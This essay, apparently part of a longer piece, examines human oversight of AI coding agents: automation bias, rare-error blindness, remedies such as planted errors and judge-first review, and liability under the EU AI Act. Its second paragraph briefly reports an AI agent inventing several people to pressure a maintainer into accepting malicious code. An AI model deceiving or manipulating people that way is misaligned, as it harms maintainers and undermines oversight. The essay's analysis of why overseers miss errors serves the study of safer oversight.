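For those who think people can exercise control in advance, it matters who writes the rules. A developer can tell the check which systems to trust and which actions it must never allow, which amounts to writing an agenda for the check to enforce. A developer who accepts the defaults relies on Anthropic's agenda. Auto mode also ignores some of the developer's own rules, such as permission to run every Python command without review, because such a command can do almost anything. This is probably safer, but it gives the developer less say.

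Sceptics about oversight can cite the experiment as good evidence that overseers often fail, but it does not show that they must. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an open-source maintainer who, in July 2026, refused malicious code from an AI agent that had invented several people to press for its approval. Sceptics might also welcome the fact that removing the prompts makes it harder for a company to blame the developer alone. Under manual approval, the company can blame the developer for a click that most of the testers would also have made. Under auto mode, the log records that the check allowed the command. The developer could still get the blame for not reviewing the command personally, since Anthropic recommends doing so when the stakes are high.

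The views differ partly because auto mode can make an agent safer without giving its overseer more control. If a developer was approving everything by reflex, switching to auto mode probably prevents some harm and takes away almost no control. The developer could gain some control by using the time saved to add a rule that the agent must never change existing invoices, and by giving it a read-only account in case the check misses an attempt. They would then control whether the agent overwrote the invoices, even if they never answered a prompt.

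## Automation bias and what reduces it

A read-only account protects the invoices even when the developer isn't paying attention. Most other kinds of oversight depend on someone noticing that the agent is wrong. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, but the experiment doesn't show why. Automation bias is one possible explanation. Several other causes can produce the same mistake, and they call for different remedies.

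### Why overseers miss errors

Suppose the developer approves the agent's request to run a command that will overwrite last year's invoices. The approval prompt shows the command will change 4,000 records, although only a few hundred invoices were wrong.

| Cause | What happened | When the developer would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | They saw the number but assumed the agent had a good reason for it | If they had worked out the change themselves, with no agent to defer to |
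| Complacency | They didn't look at the number, because the agent had been right all week | If the agent had made mistakes recently |
| Fatigue | They looked at the number but were too tired to take it in | Earlier in the day |
| Lack of expertise | They didn't know how many invoices the fix should affect | Only with more knowledge |

Even an expert free of automation bias can miss an error that is hard to see, so researchers cannot show that the bias caused a mistake unless they know how people do without the machine. Many studies of AI oversight lack that comparison. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to the people judging it.

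Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Approving the overwrite is an error of commission. If the agent reports that the job is finished and the developer doesn't notice that forty customers no longer have an invoice, that is an error of omission.

In one of the founding experiments, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to watch a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. They knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only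 the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about two thirds of the time. Lack of expertise cannot explain the lower score with the aid, because students with the same training did almost perfectly without it.

### Attention and expertise

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The person pays less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling well. As hours pass without a failure, that choice seems sensible, so they pay it even less. Automation bias can also affect someone who checks. They may look at the contrary evidence, as the developer looked at the number 4,000, without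 thinking about it enough to notice that it conflicts with the agent's request.

Experts are affected too, which is unsurprising on this account. Expertise helps people interpret what they attend to, but experts' attention is also limited, and a reliable machine gives them the same reason to direct it elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

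Experience can reduce automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

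### Doctors and programmers checking AI

Language models may worsen automation bias because they present wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

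The effect of a wrong suggestion on a physician who read it was probably larger than 14 points, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no error and some physicians did not consult the model. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but it does not show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

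Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 programmers had the agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks. The programmers readily noticed the visible failures, but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence may therefore be a poor indication that the agent's work is correct.

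Some of these misses probably came from lack of skill, but the study can't show how many, because it had no group that wrote the functions without an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three everyday tasks, and 16 of 31 completed attempts were wrong. In one, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a pizza order, but the browser showed only two in the cart.

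Other studies have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice persuaded them. The advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments, so it introduced more errors than it fixed.

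People also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians kept a wrong answer about 36% of the time when the model was right, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 35% of the time when the model was wrong. If automation bias were the only influence, they would almost never have rejected the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

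An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of its 50 physicians access to a language model. Those with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access therefore left most of the model's advantage unused, and making them more suspicious of AI would not have helped. An overseer needs to judge when to distrust an agent, which is harder than trusting it more or less overall.

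### When errors become rare

When an AI agent makes fewer errors, its overseer is more likely to miss each one. This is partly because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy without advice from a machine. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

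Taking the majority verdict of several people did not help. If each person misses slightly more than half of the cancerous cells, most of the group will usually miss them too. A company could instead let any one reviewer block a command, but this would also block more harmless commands. Reviewers who have all seen the same long run of good requests will also tend to miss the same bad one.

Paying less attention to warning signs can be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose a suspicious feature, such as an unusually large number of records, appears in 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones. If one request in ten is dangerous, a request with this feature has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, the chance is less than 1%. A developer who has learned to ignore the feature will then be right about more than 99% of the requests that have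 it. Their mistake is to treat a false alarm as being as bad as a lost database.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the effect of a visible failure on programmers wore off quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for task difficulty. The programmers cannot have lost their skill within one task, so reduced attention is a more likely explanation.

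According to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

A safer agent can still be the better choice for a company, even if its overseer catches a smaller share of dangerous requests. Suppose an agent improves from 100 dangerous requests in every thousand to one, while the overseer's catch rate falls from a half to a tenth. On average, the number of dangerous requests that get through falls from 50 to 0.9 per thousand. The company's data are far safer, but the overseer now does almost nothing to protect them.

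### Testing the remedies

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply. Dissanayake and colleagues told all their participants that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program, but the participants still missed 61% of the silent defects. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough.

Training costs more, and its effect depends on what it teaches. The physicians in the trial in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The planted errors still misled them, though they might have done worse without the course. The programmers who were more skilled in Python did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowing the work helps overseers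 more than knowing the tool, but knowledge of the work takes years to acquire.

Planted errors address rarity directly, and the evidence for them is better. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images for rewards. One in five of the unlabelled cells was cancerous. The platform mixed in cells with a known answer and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of the known cells were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones but raised more false alarms. Planted errors also take time to review. If one of the sixty requests in a job were dangerous, a company would have to add about 14 fake dangerous requests to make a fifth of the total dangerous.

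Showing people what they missed may also help. The programmers saw how their first three functions had performed before starting on the next three, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this improvement.

Another approach is to make the overseer form a judgement before seeing the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who judged first scored 8.9 points lower. Among those who followed the instructions, judging first also added about a minute and a half to a case of ten and a half minutes.

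The AI in this trial was usually right, so seeing its answer early was mostly an advantage. The researchers planted no errors, and judging first might still protect people from wrong advice. But judging first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and could then revise their own. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often repeated the clinician's diagnoses. It included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% where the AI did. A developer who writes down what a fix should change before reading the agent's plan should therefore probably not show the agent those notes.

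Reducing the number of prompts can help, largely apart from any effect on tiredness, by making dangerous requests less rare among those the developer sees. If an automatic check approves nine tenths of the harmless requests and passes on the rest, the dangerous share of what the developer sees rises from about one in sixty to one in seven. But nobody looks at the requests the check approves, so any dangerous command among them goes straight through. How much review a company needs also depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

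The remaining prompts should make it easy to object. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

Evidence gathered independently of the AI is probably the most dependable remedy. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could see the sources that a model cited. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer 92% of the time if none of its sources seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time if one did. These figures come from 48 decisions, but they suggest that evidence chosen by the model can make its mistakes more convincing. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

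For the invoice job, this means adding up a few invoices by hand or querying the database directly, rather than reading the agent's account. Such checks take time. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though the 10.8 minutes include the repair.

*Design for Operator Contestability* (Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, 2025) proposes that designers build reasons for doubt, which philosophers call defeaters, into the system. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false, such as a corrected total that disagrees with the customer's contract. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for the conclusion are bad, such as a real order that reached the supposed test database ten minutes ago. The paper also requires that operators have the authority and mental capacity to act on these reasons.

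A prompt that gives the overseer reasons for doubt is more promising than one that describes what the agent intends to do, because it directs attention to what the overseer would otherwise overlook. But the argument for it is philosophical, and no trial has tested it. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the requirements of a task and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The proposal might do better, because an assumption is not in itself a reason for doubt. But designers would have to anticipate what could go wrong, and if every request came with three reasons for doubt, developers would soon stop reading them.

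### Who has to reduce the bias

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems only to enable awareness of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise this duty in *Automation bias in the AI Act* and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly.

They also object to how the Act divides the work between providers and deployers. The provider of a coding agent can design the agent's prompts and explain the bias in the documentation, but it has no influence over whether the developer supervises one agent or five, works until midnight, or gets a bonus for closing tickets. The deployer decides those things, yet the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. If the developer misses the overwrite because of both the prompts and the workload, each company can blame the other.

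The duty is also hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a warning exists but can hardly tell whether the developer working at eleven at night was aware of the bias, or whether it caused a particular approval. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. A standard could, for instance, require companies to measure how many planted errors their overseers catch, which would be easier to verify than their awareness of the bias.

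### Who answers for a predictable mistake

It seems harsh to blame the developer for approving the overwrite if most people would have done the same. Common mistakes can still deserve blame. Most drivers sometimes speed, and they are at fault because they could choose to slow down. But the developer cannot simply choose to notice what their attention has passed over. If careful people regularly make the same mistake under the same conditions, making it is poor evidence of carelessness.

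The developer may still be responsible for something they did earlier. Someone who knows that they stop reading after thirty requests could take a break, or query the database before approving any change to it. If they could easily have taken these precautions but didn't, they would be at least partly responsible for the result, because it could be traced back to that failure. Developers who could not change the number of requests, their hours or the agent's access had fewer opportunities to take precautions.

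The people who designed the task could usually have foreseen that someone who answers sixty requests in an evening will probably miss the one that matters. This risk is specific enough to suggest precautions, such as grouping the requests or restricting the database account. The evidence makes it increasingly hard for a supplier or employer to deny that they should have known about it.

Designers and overseers can both be to blame when oversight fails. The NTSB blamed the distracted safety driver for the Uber crash in Tempe, but it also criticised Uber for lacking adequate mechanisms to deal with complacency among its drivers. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* uses the same crash to argue that companies should have to test whether oversight works. A company that skips such a test risks other people's safety, even if its overseer is also careless.

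Requiring developers to know about automation bias could unfairly shift blame onto them. People who know about a danger are normally more responsible for avoiding it, so a company could use a signed training record to argue that the developer was at fault. But awareness does little to reduce the bias, and a developer who has read the warning but can't control how many requests arrive is hardly more likely to catch the dangerous one.
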